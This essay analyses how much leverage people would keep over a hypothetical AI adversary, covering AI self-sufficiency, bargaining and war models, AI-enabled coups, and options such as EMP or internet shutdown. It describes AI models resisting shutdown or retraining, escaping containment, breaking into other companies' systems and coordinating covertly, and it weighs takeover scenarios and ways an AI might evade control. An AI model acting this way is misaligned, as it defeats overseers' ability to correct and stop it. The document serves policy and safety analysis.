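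European governments are working on one possible remedy. *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism* (Nowakowsky, 2026) describes a plan for separate working groups on territory, ceasefire monitoring, guarantees for Ukraine and European security, along with a way to restore sanctions on Russia quickly. If Russia were in A's position in the Paraguay example, it would attack again once its chance of winning rose above 0.80. If taking over the fortified cities raised that chance to 0.85, Russia would attack. If restored sanctions reduced Russia's payoff from attacking by 0.10, on top of its losses from fighting, the threshold would rise to 0.90 and the peace would hold.

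This would work only if Russia expected the Europeans to restore the sanctions and thought the sanctions would hurt. Russia has kept fighting through more than four years of them.

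## An AI adversary that needs no human labour or consent

The drones and robots in Ukraine still need pilots, factory workers and foreign suppliers. An AI adversary would also need people at first, because its computers would depend on mines, factories and power stations around the world. Its independence can be measured as the share of its output it could maintain if people supplied nothing. An AI with no independence would stop if people refused to work or fight for it, but their refusal would not reduce a fully independent AI's output, so the need for human consent would not limit it.

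### What AI still needs from people

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could go on copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. To keep running, it would have to repair its power plants, data centres and the robots that do the repairs. To grow, it would also have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips onto them, and build more data centres and power plants. AI systems can't do all this today.

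In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate how soon AI could do without human labour. Cotra guesses that sustaining the world's AI systems currently takes tens of millions of people, although she knows of no map of the supply chain detailed enough to count them.

Chips may be the hardest thing for an AI to make without human labour. AI companies rely heavily on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, whose staff know many things that no textbook covers, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Timothy Lee, a journalist who writes about robotics, thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because chips are scarce and automating their production would be profitable. She also expects more capable systems to work out unfamiliar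 tasks by trial and error.

Humanoid robots are also scarce. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites an estimate by Counterpoint Research that manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months. Most of the growth came from places such as theme parks and shops. Even if each of those 38,000 robots could do everything a person can, they would replace fewer than one in 250 workers in a workforce of ten million.

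Robots can't do nearly that much yet. The Californian company Figure tested its robots in 30 unfamiliar homes on tasks such as making beds and folding towels, and they completed 56% of the trials (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). A model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed only 9%. That gap supports Cotra's view that robots are limited more by their software than by their bodies.

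Industry is still mostly experimenting with humanoid robots. According to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), the logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 of them in warehouses over four years if trials succeed. Carmakers are introducing them too, but experts cited in The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) doubt that the robots will bring the promised efficiency gains.

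If the fourth quarter matches the third and shipments then double every year, the total will pass ten million in 2033. Lee doubts such a trend would make people unnecessary. Robots that break down every week need a lot of repair, and it is often cheaper to let a simple machine do most of a job and pay someone to do the rest. He puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. Cotra thinks it could happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She also thinks very capable AI might invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, which would make humanoid robots unnecessary.

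An AI could spread to existing computers without building anything. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that models could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks for renting computing power. That may already be out of date. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions a test at OpenAI in which about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. But copies on stolen computers would still depend on people to keep the power on and replace broken parts.

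An AI adversary might also get people to do the work that robots couldn't. Lee thinks that an AI could direct workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, if the workers put up with it. He expects it to need far more than a few thousand workers, because the jobs are scattered across the world, in places such as Chilean mines. Cotra argues that the number matters a great deal, because an AI that needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people might find enough willing helpers or force others to work for it, as the Germans forced prisoners to do much of the work at Treblinka.

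### Trading with an AI that needs people less

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks how long an AI's need for people would keep them well off. In his model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. People get a share x, and the AI uses the rest for its own goals. Three numbers determine whether they can both gain from trade:

- θ is the AI's independence from humans, from 0 to 1.
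- x̄ is the share people need to sustain the work and institutions that the AI relies on.
- x<sub>h</sub> is the share that would leave people as well off as they were before AI.

People had all the resources before AI, but the share they need, x<sub>h</sub>, is less than 1 because AI makes resources more productive in human hands. In the version Mohseni uses for calculations, x<sub>h</sub> is 1/s, where s is how many times more productive the resources become. If s is 5, people need a share of 0.2.

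Suppose the AI is indifferent to people. If it gives them nothing, it produces a fraction θ of what it could produce with all the resources and full human support. If it gives them a share x that is at least x̄, it produces 1 − x. It therefore gains from the exchange only if x is less than 1 − θ, while people are better off than before AI only if x is more than x<sub>h</sub>. A share that satisfies both exists only if

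θ < 1 − max(x<sub>h</sub>, x̄)

The AI's capability does not appear in this condition because it multiplies the AI's output by the same factor with or without people. If s is 5 and x̄ is 0.05, for example, exchange fails once θ reaches 0.8.

| AI's independence (θ) | Upper limit on people's share | People's welfare at that limit (before AI = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 145 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 123 |
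| 0.8 | 0.2 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 62 |

This result is about welfare, not survival. At a θ of 0.9, the AI would still produce more by giving people 0.05 of the resources than by working alone, so it would have a reason to keep its workers alive, though much poorer than before. At a θ of 0.95, it would no longer have that reason. The model treats people as one group and does not estimate how many of them the AI would need. Even below 0.95, the AI might have no reason to support people who did no useful work for it.

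A low θ does not guarantee a good deal either. In any bargain, a party can count on only what it would have if the talks failed. If a breakdown would cost people half their earlier welfare, an AI with enough bargaining power could hold them to 50 on the table's scale, even if it depended on them completely.

Competition between AI systems for human workers could raise people's share, but never above 1 − θ. Competition between people would lower it, because groups that can supply the same thing undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Mohseni calculates an example in which 5% of people control something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as chips. They stay better off than before AI until θ reaches 0.92, while everyone else starts to need the AI to care about them at a much lower θ.

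Mohseni assumes that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable, and he acknowledges that new tasks for people might keep appearing. AI could also reduce the resources needed to support people. If s rose to 20, x<sub>h</sub> would fall to 0.05 and exchange could work until θ reached 0.95. But people need some land, food and energy however productive the economy becomes. The exchange condition also leaves out the losses people could inflict on an AI, which might give them leverage even after it stopped needing their work.

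### Could an AI kill everyone?

*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025) describes a study at RAND, an American research institute, of whether an AI could kill everyone. Vermeer and two colleagues tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They did not consider whether an AI would try to kill everyone, and they did not count catastrophes that left survivors.

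They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. They thought that even detonating the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Very large quantities of greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide could also make the planet uninhabitable. The team concluded that extinction was possible but would be immensely difficult to cause.

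Vermeer's team found that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without human support after society began to collapse

On this account, people could stop an AI by refusing to help it, which would be a limit of consent. The AI would reach a limit of capacity if it killed too many of the people it relied on.

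The Existential Risk Observatory replied that the team had no good reason to consider only three methods, since an AI much smarter than the researchers might find others. It also argued that an AI could take control first and kill people later. Conquerors rarely need to kill everyone to take over a country. The Netherlands, with 9 million people, surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 in Rotterdam. An AI in control of the world could then take as long as it liked to kill everyone, and could order or pay people to help.

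The Dutch example understates the force a conqueror needs, because Germany had already fought the Dutch army for four days. But the objection still weakens the study's reassuring conclusion, because an AI that had conquered people could make them build the robots and factories it lacked. It would not need to be independent of human labour until it killed the last of them. Cotra similarly thinks that AI might take over the world while still depending on people for important physical work.

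Some optimists expect AI's dependence on human infrastructure to protect humanity from extinction. *Why They Disagree* (2025) includes the argument that AI will become superintelligent before it can operate without that infrastructure, so if civilisation collapsed, the AI would stop working and some people would survive. Billions might still die in the collapse.

Lo and Zhao reach a similar result with a model of evolution. AI systems that share the same software and infrastructure can all fail together, and people restore them. If AI harms people so much that their numbers fall, the remaining people can restore fewer systems, so the AI population shrinks at the next failure and does less harm. Under the model's assumptions, AI that can't restore itself never drives the human population to zero, but this protection disappears once AI can recover without help.

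The AI systems in this model do not plan ahead, but an AI adversary could. If it understood that it still needed people, it would have a reason to build up its own industry before attacking them.

### Replacing soldiers and officials

People who want to seize power have always needed help from others. The Tsar fell in 1917 after regiments in Petrograd joined the protesters, and the coup in Tokyo in August 1945 failed because senior generals refused to take part. The summary of *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators today rely on soldiers and civil servants, and the full report argues that advanced AI could make such helpers unnecessary.

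The report, written for the research group Forethought, considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. Someone with access to an AI system's training could give it a secret loyalty that would be hard to detect. A small group could also keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan a coup. Davidson and colleagues think that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the people most likely to try to seize power, and that they could succeed even in established democracies.

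The Holocaust and the Rwandan genocide suggest that governments can usually find enough people to kill for them. The need for consent can do more to prevent coups, because a few generals or regiments can decide the outcome by refusing to take part. If AI systems took over their jobs, nobody would be left to refuse unless the systems were built to reject illegal orders.

A coup of this kind would have human leaders, but it could also help an AI adversary. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argued that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it. The AI could then take power for itself. If it instead handed power to the plotters, that would at least be evidence that AI systems do what their users want.

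People could also lose this influence gradually. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought. As Mohseni summarises their argument, automation would remove that reason. A government that depends on its people for taxes and soldiers has to keep enough of them willing to provide both. If machines did the fighting and automated companies paid the taxes, the government could ignore its people. Mohseni compares this to the finding that states that depend little on their citizens' taxes, often because they have oil, tend to be less accountable to them.

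Elections and laws might still protect people after their work had lost its value. But workers could no longer defend those institutions by striking, nor soldiers by disobeying orders. This could happen without any AI attacking anyone, so people might already have lost much of their leverage by the time an AI adversary appeared.

### Would an independent AI have a reason to harm people?

An AI that doesn't need people may also have little reason to attack them. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving AI systems rights, such as owning property and making contracts, so that they would gain more from trade than from violence. In the discussion that followed, Barnett argued that as people became less important to the economy, AI could harm them more easily but would gain less from doing so. He compared people to today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never get in anyone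 else's way. But if hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, others might have a reason to fight them.

One critic of Barnett argued that if AI systems didn't care about people, they could all gain by agreeing to wipe people out and take what they owned. The critic added that people would have less to bargain with as they lost the ability to offer or threaten anything. Barnett replied that AI systems might adopt rules against harming weaker agents, since each could one day be the weaker one. He also argued that even if AI systems extorted concessions, AI would create so much value that people would not be worse off than if it had never existed. Barnett also considered the objection that people might be like wild animals, which die when people clear their forests even though nobody sees them as a threat. He thought people would be safer than wild animals because they can negotiate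 and trade, and might use technology to keep up with AI.

Hunter-gatherers are a poor example for Barnett's case. British settlers in Tasmania did not need Aboriginal people's labour but still drove them off their land.

Mohseni agrees with Barnett that if an AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything people have, trade would no longer benefit both sides, but people would keep what they had. People would be worse off if the AI wanted the same resources, because it could outbid them for land, energy and materials without having to fight them. The economics writer Noah Smith is generally optimistic about human jobs, but he makes an exception for this case. He notes that if energy can be turned into more computing, it could be profitable to starve people to make more AI. Horses are a partial precedent. Most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors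 and cars replaced them, though nobody regarded them as enemies.

How much an AI would take depends on whether its goals can be satisfied. Mohseni calculates how much weight a fully independent AI would have to give human welfare, relative to its own goals, to leave people as well off as before. In an example where people need a fifth of the resources, the weight must be at least 0.24 if the AI's capability is 1 and at least 0.97 if its capability is 100. The numbers depend on how the model measures the two payoffs, but the minimum weight approaches 1 as long as the AI's use for extra resources grows faster than people's. If human productivity rose as fast as the AI's capability, the minimum would stay the same.

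Barnett's argument is much stronger for an AI with limited goals. Mohseni accepts that such an AI would have little reason to harm people who cared only about what they could consume, because satisfying them would take few resources. But people may also want to be able to correct the AI, and a correction could stop it from achieving even a limited goal. To accept their control, the AI would have to care about people to some extent, and it would have to care more if they were good at exercising that control.

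## Could people impose costs on an AI that runs in many copies?

People might still have leverage over an AI that no longer needed their work if they could make it lose something it valued. Most soldiers and leaders in past wars wanted to stay alive, but an AI that runs in many copies may not care whether any one copy survives. In that case, a threat against it would have to target something else.

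### What an AI could lose

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and each running copy is a program that uses that file. Copies of the same model are interchangeable except for whatever each has learned or done since it started. Companies already run them in large groups. For example, OpenAI has run 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

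If someone shut down one of 10,000 copies of an AI, the group would lose that copy's unsaved work but could start a replacement on the same chips. Destroying the chips as well would reduce the group's capacity by one ten-thousandth. To do serious harm, people would have to take away something all the copies rely on.

Computing power is the most obvious example, since an AI with half as many chips can run only half as many copies. Money matters if the AI has to rent computers or pay people to help it. Delay hurts an AI that is racing against human defences or a rival AI, but does little harm to a patient one. Secrecy may be the only one of these that people could damage by capturing a single copy, because investigators could learn from it how the others were hiding. The AI would probably value all of these only as means to its goal, and people can threaten its progress towards that goal only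 if they know roughly what the goal is.

### Cheap copies, expensive hardware

Copying a large model is much easier than running it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, dozens of times the memory of a high-end gaming graphics card. To run at a useful speed, each copy needs a server full of specialised chips. Within days of introducing K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*).

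One of these chips, including its cooling, uses roughly as much electricity as an average American home. A data centre with 100,000 of them is hard to hide and easy to cut off. It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing. A few copies of a rogue AI on rented servers might look like any other customer's programs.

Developers also can't recall a model after publishing its weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep, modify and run them. Published models are not far behind the best closed ones, whose weights are kept private. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap was briefly even smaller in October, when K3.1 Pro came out and only one closed model scored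 higher on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

If these gaps persist, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model could appear in a downloadable one three to six months later. From then on, people could limit how many copies run and how fast, but they could not delete every copy.

### How much damage would be enough

In Mohseni's model, γ (gamma) measures the harm people could do to an AI. It is the output the AI would lose if bargaining broke down, as a share of what it could produce with all the resources and full human support. If γ is 0.3, the AI would lose 30% of that output in a breakdown.

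Suppose the AI needs nothing from people and doesn't care about them. If it gives them a share x of the resources, it produces 1 − x of its maximum. If it refuses and they carry out their threat, it produces 1 − γ. It therefore prefers to pay only if x is less than γ. People are better off than before AI only if x is more than x<sub>h</sub>, so a share that achieves both exists only if

x<sub>h</sub> < γ

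If x<sub>h</sub> is 0.2, as in the earlier example, people must be able to destroy more than a fifth of the AI's output.

The AI's capability didn't affect whether trade could work, but it matters a great deal here. Suppose people can destroy 10 units of output, no matter how much the AI produces.

| AI's maximum output | γ | People's welfare at the most the AI would pay (before AI = 100) |
|---|---|---|
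| 20 | 0.5 | 145 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 113 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 62 |

A threat that would protect people when the AI produces 20 units would fail when it produces 100, because people would then need to be able to destroy more than 20 units.

A threat can also add to the leverage people still have from their work. If the AI's independence, θ, is 0.9, their work is worth 10% of its output, which is less than the 20% they need. If they can also destroy 15% of its output, their combined leverage is 25%, which is enough.

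But a threat, unlike trade, doesn't give the AI a reason to keep the people it deals with. An AI that makes concessions only to avoid damage would do better if people did not exist, so it has a reason to protect its computers or to disarm people.

The AI also has to believe the threat. If people could destroy 40% of its output but it thought their attack had only a 40% chance of working, its expected loss would be 16%, and it would refuse to give up a fifth of its output to avoid the attack. Fear of retaliation helped keep poison gas off the battlefield in the Second World War because each side knew the other could carry out its threat. An AI might doubt a threat if carrying it out would harm people more than giving in to the AI.

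### Electromagnetic pulse, internet shutdown and counter-AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, November 2025) examines three ways to attack an AI that has spread around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe. Vermeer chose options that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone. The paper is about defeating an AI and doesn't discuss deterrence, but people could also threaten to use anything that could defeat an AI.

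| Option | Possible effect on the AI | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Destroys its electronics or cuts off their power | Damages power grids and communications, and could start a nuclear war |
| Internet shutdown | Slows its copying and coordination | Disrupts finance, public safety, traffic control and industry |
| Specialised counter-AI | Uses up its computing power or deletes its copies | Could get out of control and cause damage of its own |

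The electromagnetic pulse would come from nuclear warheads exploding up to about 100 km above the ground. Where the pulse is strongest, it could induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, enough to destroy small electronic parts. But each explosion would produce at least three quarters of that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The attackers would also have to wait between explosions to let the atmosphere recover.

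Buildings offer some protection, and a windowless one with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold. Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded, while the pulse could severely damage the electricity grid. The attack could therefore black out whole countries without destroying the AI's chips. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer doubts the option is viable.

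Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but hard. One method relies on the information that networks exchange about which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone companies withdrew this information at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of those companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other routes.

People could also target the servers that help translate website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the root servers at the top of this system, and nine are headquartered in the United States. If those servers went offline, most lookups would fail after about a day, when copies of their records stored elsewhere expired. An AI could avoid this by using the numerical addresses directly.

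People could also physically disconnect the internet's exchange points and undersea cables. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 cables are in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete its copies, without the internet to help them organise the search.

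Vermeer considers specialised AI the most likely of the three options to work, though it is still speculative. One type, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto the computers the rogue AI was using and consume their processing power. Another would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. The defenders could run these programs in entire data centres, while the rogue AI might have to rely on machines it had broken into.

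But a program capable of defeating a rogue AI might need so much independence that people could not control it either. Its makers could build in a kill switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

None of the three options gives people a dependable way to destroy a fifth of an AI's output. An electromagnetic pulse might do that much damage, but it could hurt people more than the AI, which makes it a poor threat. These results apply when an AI has already spread around the world and one country acts alone. If governments knew which data centres an AI was using, they could cut the power. Vermeer argues that they could respond in more places and do less damage if they planned together before a crisis.

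### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND also tested how officials might respond to such an AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a two-hour exercise first run in spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president.

In the first part, a cyberattack hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second part, set a week later, the participants learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents had spread through systems around the world and were taking over factories. They had not communicated with anyone, and their motives were unknown.

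The participants' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. The United States could hardly do both, so blaming the wrong attacker in the first week could have ruined the response to the real one. In all four runs, participants wanted a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI, set up before any crisis.

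Participants also wanted to shut down infected machines, but thought the government had little ability to do so. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, how to disconnect them safely, or how to work quickly with the companies that made them, some of them foreign. In the second part, every group wanted to counterattack but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread so far.

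The groups also struggled to work out what the AI wanted and how to communicate with it. Without that knowledge they could try to destroy it, but they could not make a useful threat or offer.

The exercise is better evidence about government preparation than about AI. The designers decided how far the agents had spread, so the participants' pessimism partly reflects the scenario. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts from RAND and other organisations. But some of the officials had held senior posts, and the gaps the participants found, such as the lack of a shutdown plan, would also matter against a much weaker AI.

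### Stopping a model on its developer's computers

A developer has far more control over an AI that is still on the developer's own computers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access, behind three layers of isolation, and has its strongest models work in teams to try to break out.

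OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop any of the company's research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system works even if researchers haven't built a stop function into their own programs, and if it fails, the models' output stops.

The 35 seconds start only after someone has noticed a problem and decided to act. In September 2026 a research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But an automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until 1 October.

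OpenAI's control over a model also weakens as more people use it. Before releasing a model to the public, OpenAI gives it to its own staff, and the model can then reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. At that stage, OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on monitoring and on the model behaving as intended. It could still switch off every copy on its own computers, but its Control Room could not reach a copy of the weights on someone else's.

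### Can models copy and sustain themselves?

To survive without its developer, a model would have to obtain its own weights, find enough computing power to run them, keep buying or stealing it, and avoid detection. Incidents since the International AI Safety Report's sceptical judgement in February 2026 suggest that some of these steps have become easier.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in the July test also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. They found a way to exchange messages, although developers had meant to keep them separate. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". In August it warned that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest category of cyber capability in the company's safety framework.

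These incidents are evidence that models can get past barriers, coordinate and break into other computers, but much weaker evidence that a model could keep itself running. In both July and September, the models appear to have been running on OpenAI's computers when they reached outside systems, so the company could still stop them. A model that had copied itself elsewhere would have to keep control of suitable servers for weeks or months while their owners investigated missing capacity or unexpected bills.

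If a model's weights are published, an AI can download them as easily as a person can, but it would still need servers to run them. It could switch to a smaller model that runs on ordinary computers, but that model would probably be less capable.

### Would control of chips and power last?

The strongest argument that people would keep their leverage is that an AI needs more hardware to grow. If it doubles its output by doubling its data centres, people have twice as many targets, and γ need not fall. An AI that ran half its operations in ten data centres that people could switch off would have a γ of about 0.5 whether it produced 20 units or 100. It could protect itself by spreading out over many small machines, but it would lose some output because they would exchange data slowly and run a large model poorly.

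Governments could strengthen this leverage by treating advanced chips somewhat like nuclear material. They could record where the chips are, monitor shipments, crack down on smuggling and require features that reveal a chip's location. When SpaceX blocked Russian units' Starlink terminals in Ukraine, it gave a small example of how quickly a supplier can cut off something an army relies on.

But hardware and software keep improving. If each unit of output needs fewer chips, the same number of hidden servers can do more harm, and the AI can do more work with the data centres that survive an attack. An AI could also build its own power plants and chip factories, or put its computers in countries whose governments refuse to switch them off. Mohseni assumes that γ will fall as AI becomes more capable, but does not derive this from the model. Whether γ falls depends on whether people's ability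 to do damage keeps pace with the AI's output.

People's dependence on AI may weaken their leverage first. As hospitals, banks and power companies come to rely on the same data centres as the AI, switching off those data centres will hurt people more. The AI's γ might still be 0.5, but the AI would have less reason to believe that anyone would carry out a threat to shut them down.

Better defences could partly make up for this. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that if people could stop a superintelligent AI whenever it tried to do harm, they would also be protected from anyone who tried to use one to seize power, and even published weights would no longer threaten human survival. Such defences would help people keep what they had without threatening the AI, but nobody has shown that they would work against an AI much more capable than the people who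 built the defences.

As Mohseni points out, control of chips would also give leverage only to the people who had it. A few governments and companies could jointly refuse to supply an AI with chips or power, but the AI might be able to satisfy them with small concessions while giving everyone else nothing. Most people would then depend on how those governments and companies chose to treat them.

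## Could people and an AI adversary reach a settlement and keep it?

As long as people can supply something an AI needs, or can do it serious damage, both sides would lose by fighting, and some settlement should suit both. Human governments in that position still go to war, because they disagree about who would win or can't trust each other to keep a deal. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that both problems would probably be worse between people and AI.

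His argument applies to AI with roughly human-level power, because a much weaker AI would pose little risk and a much stronger one would have practically no reason to bargain with people. The AI side could be one system, many copies of it, or different systems acting together.

### Disagreement about who would win

AI companies measure their models with benchmarks, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly, but nobody knows how to turn such a score into the odds of winning a war. There have been no wars between people and AI to learn from. Many of the weapons would be new, and developers can't fully explain how their systems reach decisions.

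Two sides that are unsure who would win a war can still settle if they agree on the odds. Goldstein expects people and an AI to disagree about them, partly because the AI may analyse evidence very differently and partly because many people may keep thinking of AI as a tool. Someone who believes that AI can't fight back will see no reason to offer it anything. An AI trained on human writing might understand its opponents better than they understand it, but overconfidence on one side is enough to prevent a deal.

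### When the AI is getting stronger

Goldstein's second cause of war is shifting power. Suppose people and an AI divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The AI would win a war with probability 0.2 in the first period and 0.8 in the second. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and the winner of a war in the first period takes the prize in both.

| | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 | 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 |
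| Peace, first period | at most 1 | 0 |
| Peace, second period | at most 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Peace, total | at most 1.3 | 0.7 |

In the second period the AI could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting, so it would accept nothing less. Even if people kept the whole prize in the first period, they would end up with a total of 1.3, which is less than they would get by fighting at once. If the AI could bind itself to take only 0.4 in the second period, people would get 1.6 and the AI 0.4, and both would be better off than after a war. But once the AI was strong enough to get 0.7, it would have no reason to keep that promise.

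For people, "fighting now" might mean shutting the AI down or retraining it. An AI that expected this would have a reason to act first.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect such a shift. Models improve as developers use more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear abruptly, and AI increasingly helps to improve AI, which could create a loop in which each improvement speeds up the next. A fast shift is especially dangerous because it leaves the declining side less time to build its strength, find allies or negotiate.

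Some deals would themselves shift power, as a deal over the Golan Heights would. An AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation. If people let it improve itself, even within limits, they would be the weaker side.

### No civilians, cities or prisoners

Goldstein's third cause affects how destructive a war becomes. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the fighting and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits the fighting, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side does best by copying the other, so with these numbers it should limit the fighting only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

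Enemies who can't negotiate need an obvious line, such as a rule against using any poison gas, to know where the other side will stop. Many such lines depend on both sides having similar things to lose. A government may spare enemy civilians partly to protect its own, but any AI system might be able to fight, so there may be no AI civilians for people to spare in return. An AI that biological weapons can't harm has no reason to fear retaliation in kind for using them.

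A data centre may be the nearest thing an AI has to a city, but some data centres are inside human cities, and attacking those would kill people. An AI that could easily replace a captured copy of itself would also have little reason to treat human prisoners well in the hope of an exchange.

Goldstein suggests creating the missing counterparts. Developers could keep civilian and military AI systems clearly separate. Governments could publish a "price list", an idea he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard, naming the computing cluster they would destroy in return for each human city destroyed. They could even give AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica.

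The price list would deter an AI only if it valued the cluster enough, and an AI that could rebuild the cluster might not. An AI with its own territory could build power plants and chip factories there, which would weaken people's leverage. The electricity grid might be a better shared limit, since both sides would need it, at least until the AI had its own supply.

### A model without offers

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, reaches a bleaker conclusion from the AI's side. In the model, an AI earns 1 in every period that it runs. If it cooperates, people shut it down with probability p in each period. If it seizes control, it always succeeds, pays a one-time cost C and earns nothing in that period, but people can never shut it down. With d as the weight the AI gives to the next period relative to the current one, its expected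 totals are

cooperating: 1 / (1 − d(1 − p))

seizing control: d / (1 − d) − C

For a patient AI with a discount factor d of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown each period, cooperating is worth 50.25 and seizing control is worth 99 − C, where C is what the AI loses by rebelling. It therefore rebels if C is below 48.75. A less patient AI, with d = 0.9 and a 10% risk of shutdown each period, rebels only if C is below 3.74.

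Saklakov then adds a human authority that can either trust the AI or shut it down first. If the AI would lose nothing by fighting, the authority should expect an attack and shut it down first, so there is no peaceful equilibrium.

Much of this assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt meant shutdown, the patient AI would cooperate whenever its chance of success was below about 51%, even if the attempt itself caused it no loss. The model has only one AI and one human authority, and neither can make an offer. Yet the AI's only motive for rebelling is the risk of shutdown. If a takeover caused the AI a loss of 10, people could remove that motive by cutting the risk from 1% to about 0.12% per period, provided the AI believed them.

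Another assumption, that the AI earns as much under human control as it does when free, has the opposite effect. A misaligned AI would probably achieve less of what it wanted while working for people.

### Legal rights for AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein propose changing what an AI could expect from peace. They point out that the law now treats an AI as its developer's property, which the developer can delete or retrain at will. They model the result as a prisoner's dilemma.

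| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

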